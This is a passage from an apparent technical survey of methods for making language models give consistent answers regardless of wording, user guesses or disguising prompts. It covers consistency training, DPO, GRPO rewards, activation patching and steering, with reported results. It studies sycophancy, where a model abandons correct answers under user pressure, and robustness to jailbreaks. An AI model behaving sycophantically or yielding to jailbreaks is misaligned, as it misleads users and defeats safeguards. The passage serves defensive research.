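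| Model | Picks the suggested wrong option | Biased reasoning rate | Accuracy with wrong suggestion | Accuracy without suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.5% | 23.0 points | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Control | 29.0% | 16.5 points | 50.2% | 59.9% |
| BCT | 15.6% | 3.1 points | 59.0% | 59.4% |

BCT cut the biased reasoning rate by 86% and the control cut it by 28%, so most of the improvement came from pairing wrapped prompts with clean-prompt responses. After BCT, the model was almost as accurate with a wrong suggestion as without one. The 86% figure is imprecise because the 15.6% has a margin of error of 2.2 points, which alone allows a reduction of 77 to 96%.

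The rate was still only 4.7 points when just 2,000 of the 100,000 training examples were BCT pairs. Training on pairs that asked for the answer alone also lowered the rate, to 5.8 points, on tests where the model reasoned step by step. The instruction data made a small difference to general ability. On MT-Bench, which scores replies to varied requests out of 10, the model scored 8.35 before training, about 8.4 after training with the instruction data, and about 8.3 after training without it.

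BCT may be especially useful where people can't easily judge the reasoning. Chua and colleagues read explanations of MMLU answers and graded how well each supported its conclusion. The share of responses that argued coherently for an answer favoured by a cue fell from 27.2% in the original model to 15.1% after BCT. A human rater might reward such an argument, but BCT needs only the model's response to the prompt without the cue.

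### Why the responses should be fresh

Reusing good responses from an older dataset could save a developer effort, but Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, give two reasons not to. The old responses may follow guidelines that the developer has since changed, a problem they call specification staleness, or may come from a weaker model, which they call capability staleness. In the loss, $q$ becomes the older model's distribution, so training pulls the new model toward the older one's policies and mistakes.

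The evidence is mixed on whether training a model on an older model's responses reduces its capability. Irpan and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the GPT-3.5 Turbo responses from the original BCT experiment, and its accuracy on MMLU fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, close to the 68% that GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored on a sample of MMLU questions. When trained on its own responses instead, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89.1%. However, the open model Gemma 3 27B lost only 1.7 points when trained on the same GPT-3.5 Turbo responses, and Gemma 2 27B lost nothing.

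Old responses did less damage in experiments on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model won't refuse it. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained on responses from the previous generation, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered 87.5% of a set of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 73.1% after BCT. Its MMLU score was half a point lower than after BCT, within the margin of error. A large gap in ability between the two models probably matters more than the age of the responses.

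The argument about changed guidelines doesn't depend on these experiments. If the current model already follows the new guidelines on clean prompts, the new responses it generates as targets will follow them too. The developer still has to regenerate the targets after each change.

### Matching probabilities directly

BCT's estimate of the KL divergence is noisy because it comes from samples. If the sampled target in the plant example is D, the update pushes the model toward D, and only the average over many samples points in the right direction. A developer with access to the model's probabilities can compute the divergence directly. Its gradient for each logit is $p - q$, so a single update lowers B's logit with a strength of 0.35 and raises C's with a strength of 0.27.

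Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, used a KL penalty to make models less sensitive to the wording of instructions. They used GPT-4 to paraphrase the instructions for about a thousand training tasks or examples per model. Each batch contained the same example with its original instruction and with several paraphrases. The loss was the cross-entropy on the reference output plus 0.8 times the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities under the original and paraphrased instructions. Unlike BCT, this method needs reference outputs.

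They kept the model's weights frozen and trained only a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the input. These vectors act like extra tokens but don't correspond to any words. The table shows accuracy on selected BIG-Bench tasks, using instructions that researchers wrote for the study and the models had not seen.

| Training | Flan-T5 3B | Alpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 42.9% |
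| Soft prompt only | 52.1% | 43.0% |
| Soft prompt with KL penalty | 53.7% | 46.6% |
| All weights | 42.3% | 42.1% |
| All weights with KL penalty | 43.1% | 42.8% |

The KL penalty produced nearly all of the gain, but only when the weights stayed frozen. Updating all the weights on this small dataset lowered Flan-T5's accuracy by almost ten points. With the soft prompt and the penalty, Alpaca's accuracy gap between familiar and new instructions shrank from 4.7 points to 1.3, while its accuracy on familiar instructions hardly changed. On MMLU, accuracy with new instructions rose less, by 0.4 points for Flan-T5 and 2.1 for Alpaca. These figures compare average accuracy and don't measure how often individual answers still changed with the wording.

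### Preferring the clean-prompt response

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on two responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Irpan and colleagues used the wrapped prompt $x$, preferred the model's clean-prompt response $y_c$, and rejected its wrapped-prompt response $y_w$. The model thus learns from its bad response as well as its good one. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

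where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from its starting point. With many sampled pairs, the loss is lowest when $\pi$ is proportional to $\pi_0\,(q/\pi_0)^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1, this is simply $q$, the same result as BCT. At the common setting of 0.1, it overshoots. In the plant example C would end up at 0.78, A and D at 0.11 each, and B at almost zero. The model would sometimes pick B on its own but practically never when a user suggested it.

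DPO was less reliable than BCT. On Gemma 2 2B, it raised the share of wrong suggestions that the model resisted from 48.9% to 72.0%, about ten points more than BCT did. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it lowered the share from 86.0% to 73.0%. Overshooting could help explain the gain on Gemma, because every suggestion in the test was wrong, but it can't explain the drop on Gemini. Gemini already resisted most suggestions, so many of its training pairs probably contained two responses with the same answer. In that case, DPO may have trained it on incidental differences in wording.

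### Restating the question before answering

In the fine-tuning that Choi tested on RoParQ, the model compares wordings within a single response. Following the prompt, it restates the question, writes a paraphrase, checks that the same option is still correct, and then gives its answer with a short justification. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on that response, with no penalty for disagreement between separate runs.

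For each question, Choi measured accuracy on three wordings, across eight orders of the answer options, and took the standard deviation of the three accuracies. The published score, XParaCon, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average of these standard deviations, so a one-point rise means the average has halved. The table converts the scores back into average standard deviations, in percentage points.

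| Model and subject | Spread before | Spread after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 22.0 | 16.2 | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 15.8 | 13.8 | 69.7% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 13.9 | 13.2 | 80.2% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 26.4 | 20.1 | 73.8% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 15.1 | 16.3 | 34.4% | 40.5% |
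| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 4.5 | 3.5 | 94.2% | 95.1% |

The spread shrank in five of the six cases. But the fine-tuned models received the prompt that asks for a paraphrase and a check, while the original models received a plain prompt. The original models weren't tested on the longer prompt, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the training and how much from the instructions.

Llama's large improvement may also be partly due to how Choi selected the questions. Choi chose them because Llama answered them inconsistently, and some of that inconsistency would probably have disappeared after any change to the model or prompt. Llama's accuracy in mathematics also fell by more than five points, so the spread there shrank partly because Llama failed more consistently.

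### Rewards for agreement

Reinforcement learning can reward agreement without a fixed target response. Recent work mostly uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and gives each a reward $r$. Each response's advantage is $(r-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

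*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) applies GRPO to systems that look up documents before they answer. Rewording a question can change which documents such a system finds. For $n$ paraphrases with $g$ responses each, the reward for response $j$ to paraphrase $i$ is its average similarity to the responses to all the other paraphrases:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{(n-1)g}\sum_{u\neq i}\sum_{m=1}^{g}\mathrm{sim}(o_{ij},o_{um})$$

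The similarity measure is BLEU, which counts shared words and short phrases. It is crude but fast enough to compute for the many comparisons. Training used six paraphrases with four responses each, and each reward was estimated from three randomly chosen comparisons.

On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the training also rewarded correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B's consistency, as scored by a model judge, rose from 77.8% to 91.3%, and its exact-match accuracy rose from 56% to 77%. In an experiment with Qwen2.5 3B that tested the two rewards separately and together, rewarding agreement alone gave a consistency of 79.0%, rewarding correctness alone gave 75.0%, and rewarding both gave 81.8% and the highest accuracy.

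Training on ELI5, a set of open-ended questions that call for long answers, rewarded only agreement. Consistency rose from 62.8% to 72.7%, and judged accuracy rose from 74% to 78%. On a second long-answer dataset, consistency rose by six points, but judged accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. The training included a small KL penalty for moving away from the original model, to discourage uniformly vague answers.

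This reward treats all prompts alike, which suits paraphrases but can reinforce a user's guess when one prompt contains it. Suppose that in the plant example a response gets a reward of 1 if it matches a response to the other prompt and 0 otherwise. On the clean prompt, B's average reward is 0.45 and C's is 0.43, because B is slightly more common on the wrapped prompt. The first updates would therefore move the clean prompt's answers slightly toward B, the user's guess, while moving the wrapped prompt's answers strongly toward C. BCT avoids this by keeping the clean-prompt responses fixed.

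Other reward designs measure agreement differently. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) combines a reward for helpfulness with a penalty on differences in entropy, a measure of how much information each answer contains. Two opposite recommendations can contain equal amounts of information, so this penalty doesn't guarantee the same advice. *The Art of Interrogation* (2026), a paper on spatial reasoning, uses a verifier to score pairs of responses, one to the original prompt and one to an altered version. GRPO needs a reward for each response, so the method has to convert these pair scores into individual rewards.

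An agreement reward may add nothing when the training already rewards correct answers. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen3.5 9B lists of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked yes-or-no questions about the order. In the variants, some statements took the converse form, "Bob is behind Amy". GRPO with a reward for correctness and a bonus for agreement raised consistency from 60.0% to 83.5% on relations not in the training data. Supervised training on paired versions had left consistency on an unseen relation almost unchanged, even with a penalty on differences between their answer probabilities.

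The agreement bonus played no part in GRPO's success. Suppose three of four responses to a prompt are correct. Without the bonus, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and a bonus of 0.2 for the correct answer makes them 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 0. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so both sets give advantages of 0.58 for the correct responses and −1.73 for the wrong one. With only two possible answers, this normalisation always removes the bonus. BLEU scores can take many values, so they don't have this problem.

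Jiang and Zhai then pooled the responses to all versions of a question and stopped dividing by the standard deviation, so that the bonus for agreement could have an effect. The bonus raised consistency by 1.8 points in one run and 0.2 in another, which is no more than the usual difference between runs. The most common answer was almost always the correct one, so rewarding agreement pushed the model in nearly the same direction as rewarding correctness.

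## Replacing or steering internal states at inference time

Most of the training methods above change a model's weights so that its answers match. Researchers can instead leave the weights alone and change the internal states while the model runs. Activation patching overwrites activations from one prompt with activations recorded from another. Other forms of steering add a vector computed in advance. Both try to make answers agree by reducing differences between states, so their success depends on whether those differences cause the answers to differ.

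### How much a distance between states can change the answer

Liu and Chu treat the layers above a chosen point as a function that turns a state $h$ into the log probability of a token $y$. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the states for two equivalent prompts, and $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$. Over a short distance the function is nearly a straight line, so

$$\log \pi(y\mid h_1) - \log \pi(y\mid h_0) \approx g\cdot\Delta h, \qquad g=\nabla_h \log\pi(y\mid h_0)$$

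The gradient $g$ lists how fast the log probability changes with each coordinate of the state. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. This gives the bound

$$|\Delta\log\pi(y)| \lesssim \|g\|\,\|\Delta h\|$$

If the product on the right is close to zero, the two prompts give $y$ nearly the same probability.

Suppose states have only two coordinates, the plain version of the plant question gives C a probability of 0.70, and the gradient for C is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. The table shows three paraphrases whose states are each 5 away from the plain version's state, so the bound is 2.5 for each.

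| Difference between states | Estimated change in log probability of C | Estimated probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| (−3, −4) | −2.5 | 0.06 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0.70 |
| (3, 4) | +2.5 | 8.5 |

The first paraphrase almost eliminates C. The second has no effect because its difference is perpendicular to the gradient. The third result is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. A log probability that starts at $\ln 0.70$ can rise by at most 0.36, so the linear approximation stops being usable well before a distance of 5.

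Liu and Chu measured both factors of the bound with 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. In Llama 3.2 3B on ARC-Challenge, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank too slowly to offset this, so the bound rose with depth. The bound also rose with depth in the other models they tested, eleven in all, with at most four billion parameters. They conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart and that this is why wording changes the answers. By contrast, an image classifier they trained, ResNet-101, brought images of the same class closer together through most of its depth.

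This overinterprets the distances. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors, and the term it omits grows with the square of the distance, so the approximation is unreliable at a distance of 70. Even an exact upper bound would only show that large changes are possible. The contrast with ResNet is also weaker than it looks, because Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length one, which limits the distance between any two to 2. A distance of 70 can only come from unscaled vectors. The residual stream usually gets longer as layers add to it, and two vectors at an angle of 40 degrees are about 7 apart if their length is 10 and 68 apart if it is 100. The growth in distance may therefore come more from the vectors getting longer than from their directions diverging.

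Another problem is that the templates end differently. Some end with "Answer:", after which a letter is the natural next token. Others end with the text of option D, after which a line break or the start of a sentence is just as reasonable. Because the correct next token differs even though the request is the same, part of the difference in log probability comes from the templates rather than the model.

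Liu and Chu also found that, within each model family, models with a higher average bound tended to be more sensitive to the choice of template. Each family had only two or three models, and a correlation between models can't show that distance causes the sensitivity.

A vector's direction can matter far more than its magnitude. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, Chen (2026) trained short sequences of vectors that, when placed before logic problems, made a model reverse its correct answers. On Gemma 4 31B, they changed 54 to 56% of correct "valid" judgments to "invalid" when the problems or instructions had new wording. Random vectors of the same magnitude did so less than 1% of the time.

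### Overwriting one wording's state with another's

Activation patching is a more direct test because it changes the state and measures the effect on the answer. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris, and in the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards Paris, that activation was enough to cause the shift in this context.

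Liu and Chu applied the test to pairs of equivalent prompts. They ran one prompt up to a chosen layer, replaced its state with the other prompt's state at that layer, and ran the remaining layers as usual. They then measured how far the log probability of the correct answer differed from the other prompt's. For Qwen1.5 4B on ARC-Challenge, the average difference was 2.49 without the replacement. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the model, 1.06 halfway through and 0.73 at three quarters. At a difference of 2.49, the correct answer is about 12 times as probable under one prompt as under the other, and at 0.73 it is about twice as probable. Replacing the state at any of the three depths reduced the difference in all eleven models and on all four datasets.

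These results show that the states carry information that makes the answers differ, but not that the distance between the states causes the difference. Overwriting copies everything in the other prompt's state, including any preference for an answer that it already contains. At the last layer, copying the state at the last position would reproduce the other prompt's probabilities exactly, however far apart the two states were. We would therefore expect larger reductions at deeper layers even if distance had no effect.

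Every later layer computes only from the states below it, so replacing the states at all positions in one layer would have reduced the difference to zero. Since some difference remains, the patch must have covered only some positions, perhaps just the last. Later layers could then bring back information about the original wording from the other positions, and a deeper patch leaves fewer layers in which this can happen.

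A comparison with another change of the same size would help to separate the effect of how far the states move from the effect of what the change contains. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) uses a related control in studying the instructions developers place before a conversation. It ranks layers by how much such an instruction changes their states, then restores the states from a run without the instruction. A model passes the test only if restoring the five most affected layers changes the output more than restoring the five least affected ones.

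### Patching out a user's guess

Irpan and colleagues used patching to remove the influence of a user's wrong guess on Gemma 2 2B. They added filler tokens to the start of the shorter prompt so that the clean and wrapped prompts had the same length and the shared question lined up at the end. They then replaced the wrapped prompt's activations at every layer and position with those from the clean prompt. They stopped patching once the model began its response. The table shows how often the model avoided the suggested wrong answer on MMLU.

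| Layers patched | Avoided the suggested answer |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Layer 20 only | 65% |
| All layers | 86% |

The 86% is probably close to the maximum. After ACT training, the same model got 58.6% of unmodified MMLU questions right and about 41% wrong. If its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, it will pick any particular one about 14% of the time, and avoid it about 86% of the time, even when the prompt doesn't suggest it. Patching every layer therefore seems to remove the entire effect of the guess, as expected when almost everything the model computes from the prompt comes from the clean version.

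Patching layer 20 alone recovered 16 of those 37 percentage points. The guess can still influence the answer, because each token of the response draws on the prompt at every layer, and the prompt's states below layer 20 still contain the guess. Irpan and colleagues concluded that enforcing agreement at all layers is better than enforcing it at one, although they report only this single-layer result.

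The experiment simulates a model whose internal states on the two prompts already match, which ACT tries to achieve by training the weights. It would be pointless as a way of running an assistant, because anyone who has the clean prompt can use it directly.

### Subtracting the average effect of a guess

Steering with a precomputed vector needs no clean prompt at run time. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) writes the operation as $v + m\,d$, where $v$ is the current state, $d$ a direction and $m$ a strength. A common way to find $d$ is to subtract the mean activation for one set of prompts from the mean for a contrasting set. According to *Belief Dynamics*, nobody knows precisely why this works.

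Shapira and colleagues built such a vector to counter sycophancy. For each question $q$, they took the state at the last prompt token in layer $k$, once with a wrong suggestion from the user and once without. The steering vector is the average difference:

$$v_k = \mathbb{E}_q\big[h_k^{\text{user}}(q) - h_k^{\text{neutral}}(q)\big]$$

Two questions with two-coordinate states are enough to show the arithmetic.

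| Question | State without guess | State with guess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (4, 1) | (6, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Second | (1, 3) | (3, 2) | (2, −1) |

The average difference is (2, 0). A third question, with a guess attached, has the state (5, 4), and subtracting the average difference gives (3, 4). If the state without the guess would have been (3, 3), steering reduces the distance from that state from 2.24 to 1. Suppose also that C's lead over B is 4 minus the first coordinate. The lead is then 1 without the guess, -1 with it, and 1 after steering, so steering fully restores the lead even though the states still differ.

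The same subtraction can make things worse on other prompts. If the guess had moved the third question's state from (4.5, 2) to (5, 4), the subtraction would increase its distance from the starting point from 2.06 to 2.5. The correction also applies to a prompt without any guess, which doesn't need it, moving the state from (3, 3) to (1, 3) and tripling C's lead.

Shapira and colleagues tried the steering vector at different layers and strengths on a separate set of questions and kept the combination that most increased the correct answer's lead over the suggested one. The strength could be positive or negative, so this search also determined whether they added or subtracted the vector. They steered only the last prompt token.

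Steering helped only slightly. On new questions with familiar phrasings, when users suggested wrong answers or expressed doubt, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned its answer 57.4% of the time without steering and 55.0% with it. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate fell from 51.3% to 50.3%. Steering helped Llama more when users said which answer they wanted, lowering the rate from 57.7% to 40.5%, but it did almost nothing when users challenged an answer the model had already given.

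The intervention lowered Llama's accuracy from 62.4% to 21.6% on the factual questions of TriviaQA and from 57.0% to 45.0% on MMLU. Qwen lost 3.4 and 1.8 points. The rule for choosing the layer and strength used only the answer's lead on prompts with a suggestion, so it did not penalize settings that damaged other abilities. Shapira and colleagues did less damage when they instead set 1,000 selected weights to zero, which reduced Llama's rate to 37.5% while keeping its TriviaQA accuracy at 61.6%.

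### Shifting attention heads and MLPs towards consistency

When the variants are paraphrases, there is no version without the cue to steer towards. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Semantic Consistency of Large Language Models through Model Editing*, used the average state of consistently answered prompts as the target instead. They also changed only selected parts of the model. These were mostly attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention in each layer, along with some MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each position separately. Their procedure for Llama 2 7B Chat had four steps:

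1. GPT-4 wrote 30 versions of a task instruction, such as a request to label a film review positive or negative. The researchers used 24 for editing and six for testing.
2. They paired prompts that contained the same example under different instructions, and checked whether the model's two answers matched. They kept 250 pairs with matching answers and 250 without.
3. For each attention head and MLP, they trained a linear classifier to predict whether the answers matched. Its input was the component's output at the last token of both prompts.
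4. They selected the components with the most accurate classifiers and added a fixed vector to the output of each.

The vector $b$ for a component is its mean output on consistently answered prompts minus its mean output on all prompts. The edited output is

$$\hat m = m + \alpha b, \qquad b = \bar m_{\text{consistent}} - \bar m_{\text{all}}$$

Suppose the mean output is (2, 3) on consistent prompts and (1, 1) on inconsistent ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall mean is (1.5, 2), so $b$ is (0.5, 1), half the difference between the two group means. A strength of $\alpha = 2$ would move an output at the inconsistent mean to the consistent mean. Yang and colleagues used 5, which moves it to (3.5, 6), well beyond the consistent mean.

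The same group tested a finer-grained method in *LF-Steering* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025). It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a state as a small number of active features out of 65,536. The method then strengthens the features whose values differ most between a wording the model answers correctly and one it gets wrong. The table combines both papers' results on the same model. Each entry gives accuracy ± its standard deviation across instructions, in percentage points.

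| Method | Do two sentences mean the same? | Film reviews | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 ± 5.4 | 85.7 ± 4.9 | 46.4 ± 10.6 |
| Difference from a single pair | 49.5 ± 17.4 | 89.4 ± 4.5 | 55.7 ± 11.6 |
| Mean difference, whole layer | 68.4 ± 4.8 | 86.5 ± 4.7 | 53.9 ± 9.6 |
| Selected heads and MLPs | 68.6 ± 4.5 | 89.9 ± 4.5 | 57.5 ± 5.1 |
| Sparse features | 68.4 ± 4.4 | 90.1 ± 3.1 | 66.4 ± 3.4 |
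| Fine-tuning | 80.1 ± 2.4 | 91.4 ± 1.9 | 81.8 ± 3.9 |

A vector from a single pair helped on film reviews but cut accuracy on the sentence task by almost 18 points and tripled the spread. Averaging over many pairs avoided both problems. Editing selected components halved the spread on yes/no questions but reduced it by less than a point on the other two tasks.

Fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on every task and the smallest spread on two of the three. Some of its advantage probably comes from teaching the model the tasks themselves, which steering can't do. Editing took much less GPU time, with 0.11 hours for film reviews compared with 2.02 for fine-tuning.

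Yang and colleagues checked whether their choice of components and direction mattered. On the sentence task, accuracy fell from the unedited model's 67.2% to 61.5% when they edited randomly chosen components and to 64.5% when they added random vectors, so an arbitrary change of this kind doesn't help. However, their chosen edit gained only 1.5 points on this task, about six of its 408 test questions, and they didn't run these controls on yes/no questions, where the gain was much larger.

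It is also unclear what the added vector represents. Pairs counted as consistent whenever the two answers matched, even if both were wrong, so they will include many easy questions and many on which the model gives a default answer. The vector may therefore encode how easy a question is, or a tendency to answer yes, along with resistance to rewording.

On film reviews, edits at strengths from 1 to 7 improved accuracy, but a strength of 9 lowered it to 83.5%, below the unedited model's accuracy. Accuracy was highest with 25 edited components and declined with 35 or more. At the standard strength, the edit for the sentence task changed accuracy on news classification and on a different set of film reviews by less than a point. This suggests that the edit does little damage to other tasks, but Yang and colleagues didn't measure whether the model also became more consistent on them.

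### One vector for many prompts and tokens

Paraphrases differ from one another in many ways, and averaging those differences keeps only what they have in common. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) show that steering with such an average can repair far fewer failures than patching in states from the same problem. They changed the names in GSM8K word problems or the format of the numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars", and collected problems that a model solved only in the original wording. For Llama 3 8B, patching in states from the original wording repaired 43 of 60 failures, or 72%. Steering, which added the mean difference between states for original and changed problems, repaired 27 of 222, or 12%. It repaired 7% of failures in Qwen2.5 7B and 5% in Mistral 7B.

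The comparison somewhat favours patching, because the researchers tried patching at every layer of every failed problem. A large gap between the two methods is still plausible, because replacing Ann with Maria shifts the state in a different direction from replacing Tom with Omar, and averaging such shifts cancels out most of what matters for a particular problem.

Even within one prompt, adding a constant vector only crudely imitates the effect of a change in wording. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) took responses that a model had written under an instruction, for example to be sycophantic. They ran each response through the model again with and without the instruction, and measured the difference between the states at each token. In Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction had a strong effect on some tokens and hardly any on others, and the effect was consistently stronger at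 sentence boundaries and at points where the response could turn towards or away from flattery. A constant vector instead shifts the state by the same amount at every token. The effect of that shift also depends on the state it is added to and on the layers that follow, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out.

Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained the strength to depend on the state:

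$$\hat h = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w\cdot h + b)$$

In the earlier example, let $z$ be (−2, 0), $w$ be (1, 0), $b$ be −4 and $\alpha$ be 1. The state with the guess, (5, 4), gets a strength of 1, which corrects it to (3, 4). The state without the guess, (3, 3), needs no correction and gets a strength of 0, so it doesn't change.

Heyman and Vandeputte tested the method on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They set the steering strength so that all methods produced equally coherent text, and a model judge scored how strongly the responses showed each trait. When they steered one layer of Llama 3.2 3B, a constant vector scored 79.3 out of 100 and variable strength scored 91.1. For Qwen2.5 7B, the scores were 71.6 and 83.3. Steering every layer removed the advantage, with scores of 98.9 and 98.6 on Llama. They suggest that later layers redistribute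 the effect of a constant vector to the appropriate tokens.

All of these experiments added a trait to a model's responses. Consistency requires removing the effect of a cue already in the prompt, and a method that adds traits well may be less good at removing a cue's effect.

### Matching tokens and choosing a canonical prompt

Patching is straightforward when the two prompts share the question word for word, as they do when a guess is placed before it. Paraphrases rarely line up token by token, and even a small edit, such as changing "$5" to "5 dollars", can shift everything after it if the two versions have different numbers of tokens.

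Misaligned tokens may explain why patching repaired only 3 of 60 failures in Mistral and none of 60 in Qwen in Han and colleagues' experiments. They take the low rates as evidence that the fault is spread across many parts of those models, but they patched the positions at which the two prompts differed. If the prompts had lined up token for token, patching those positions at the first layer would have come close to restoring the original problem, and most failures should have disappeared.

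In another test, the researchers set the output of one layer's MLP to zero and repeated this for different layers. This corrected 29 of Qwen's 60 failures at one or more layers, although a zero contains no information about the original wording. Almost any disturbance can evidently correct some wrong answers, so a corrected answer is weak evidence that the researchers have found the cause of the failure.

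Shapira et al. and Yang et al. avoided having to align tokens between prompts by comparing states only at the last prompt token. This works for any two prompts, but it leaves the states at earlier tokens unchanged, and later layers can use them again.

Choosing a canonical prompt is harder to avoid, because a mean difference has a direction only if one prompt in each pair is the reference. If the average includes every pair of paraphrases in both orders, a difference of (2, 1) cancels with one of (−2, −1), and the steering vector is zero. Han and colleagues treated the original benchmark wording as canonical. A developer could instead choose the wording that the model answers most accurately, but finding it requires an answer key, and the best wording may differ between questions.

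Yang and colleagues average over consistent prompts, which avoids choosing a single wording. A further measurement by Heyman and Vandeputte suggests that matching one wording exactly may be unnecessary. They compared differently worded instructions for the same trait. From layer 10 of Llama 3.2 3B onwards, their trained steering method reproduced one instruction's effect on the internal states more closely than the equivalent instructions did, so prompts for the same behaviour can still produce measurably different states.

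## Training a model to reach the clean prompt's internal state

Activation consistency training (ACT), unlike activation patching, changes the weights so that the model computes states close to the clean prompt's when given only the wrapped prompt.

### The loss and one training step

A training step for a clean prompt $x_c$ and its wrapped version $x_w$ has four parts:

1. Run the initial model on the clean prompt and record the residual stream after every layer.
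2. Run the model in training on the wrapped prompt and record the same layers.
3. Take the squared L2 distance between the two states at each layer and each matching token, and average these distances.
4. Adjust the weights to make the average smaller.

Irpan and colleagues write the loss as an average, which in full is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \frac{1}{L\,|T|}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{t\in T}\big\|h^{\theta}_{\ell,t}(x_w)-\mathrm{sg}\big(h^{\theta_0}_{\ell,t'}(x_c)\big)\big\|^2$$

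Here $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ is the set of matching positions in the wrapped prompt, and $t'$ is the position of the same token in the clean prompt. The current weights are $\theta$ and the initial weights are $\theta_0$. The stop-gradient, sg, makes training treat the clean state as a constant.

Suppose a model has two layers and the clean and wrapped prompts share one token. That token's states at the two layers are (3, 3) and (1, 2) on the clean prompt, and (5, 4) and (1, 5) on the wrapped one. The squared distances are 5 and 9, so the loss is their mean, 7. The gradient at the first wrapped state points along (2, 1), away from the clean state, so the update moves the wrapped state towards (3, 3). Unlike a steering vector, which shifts the states by the same amount on every prompt, ACT can train the model to make a different correction for each prompt.

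The target is frozen because training could otherwise also reduce the loss by shifting the clean state towards the wrapped one. The user's guess would then affect answers to prompts that don't contain it. Africa and Mani freeze the target by running the clean prompt again at every step and blocking the gradient. If that run uses the current weights, the target still drifts slowly during training. Storing the clean states once, before training, avoids the drift and the repeated forward pass.

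A frozen target doesn't guarantee that the model keeps behaving the same way on clean prompts. Computing the loss doesn't involve running the updated weights on clean prompts, so the loss doesn't penalise side effects there unless the developer adds a term for them.

ACT compares states only at prompt tokens, so the developer doesn't need to generate any responses, and the compute per step doesn't depend on response length. But ACT has no direct control over what happens once the model starts writing. Each new token can still attend to the user's guess, and ACT doesn't directly constrain the states at the guess's tokens.

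Squared distances between unscaled states can exceed 10,000, while a typical cross-entropy loss is around 1. Irpan and colleagues multiplied the ACT loss by $10^{-4}$, which worked well across model sizes. Africa and Mani used the same factor to prevent numerical overflow, because activations can reach magnitudes of 100 to 300 or more. To save memory, Irpan and colleagues trained only the attention weights, not the MLPs or token embeddings.

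### Finding the matching tokens

Irpan and colleagues compare states only on the longest matching suffix, the longest run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts. A program can find it by comparing the prompts backwards from their last tokens until two differ. In the table, the clean prompt is "What is 2 + 2?". Each word, number and punctuation mark counts as one token, and every prompt ends with an invisible end marker.

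| Other prompt | Longest matching suffix | Tokens compared |
|---|---|---|
| "I think it's 5. What is 2 + 2?" | The whole question and the end marker | 7 |
| "What is 2 + 2? I think it's 5." | The end marker | 1 |
| "What do you get if you add 2 and 2?" | "2?" and the end marker | 3 |
| "Find the sum of two and two." | The end marker | 1 |

When the guess comes before the question, the whole question matches the clean prompt, so ACT can train the model to remove the guess's effect on every question token.

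Irpan and colleagues first tried to match all token positions, but this made training unstable. A likely reason is that the tokens of the guess have no counterpart in the clean prompt. If filler tokens are added to the clean prompt at those positions, the loss pushes the state of the "5" in the guess towards that of a filler token. The residual stream at that position starts from the embedding of "5", so attention would have to cancel that embedding, while the same weights must preserve a "5" that belongs to a question.

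When a guess follows the question, only the end marker is left to compare. Comparing the question tokens as well would not help, because their states are already identical in both prompts. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes ACT less effective against jailbreaks that add text at the end, although ACT still reduced them.

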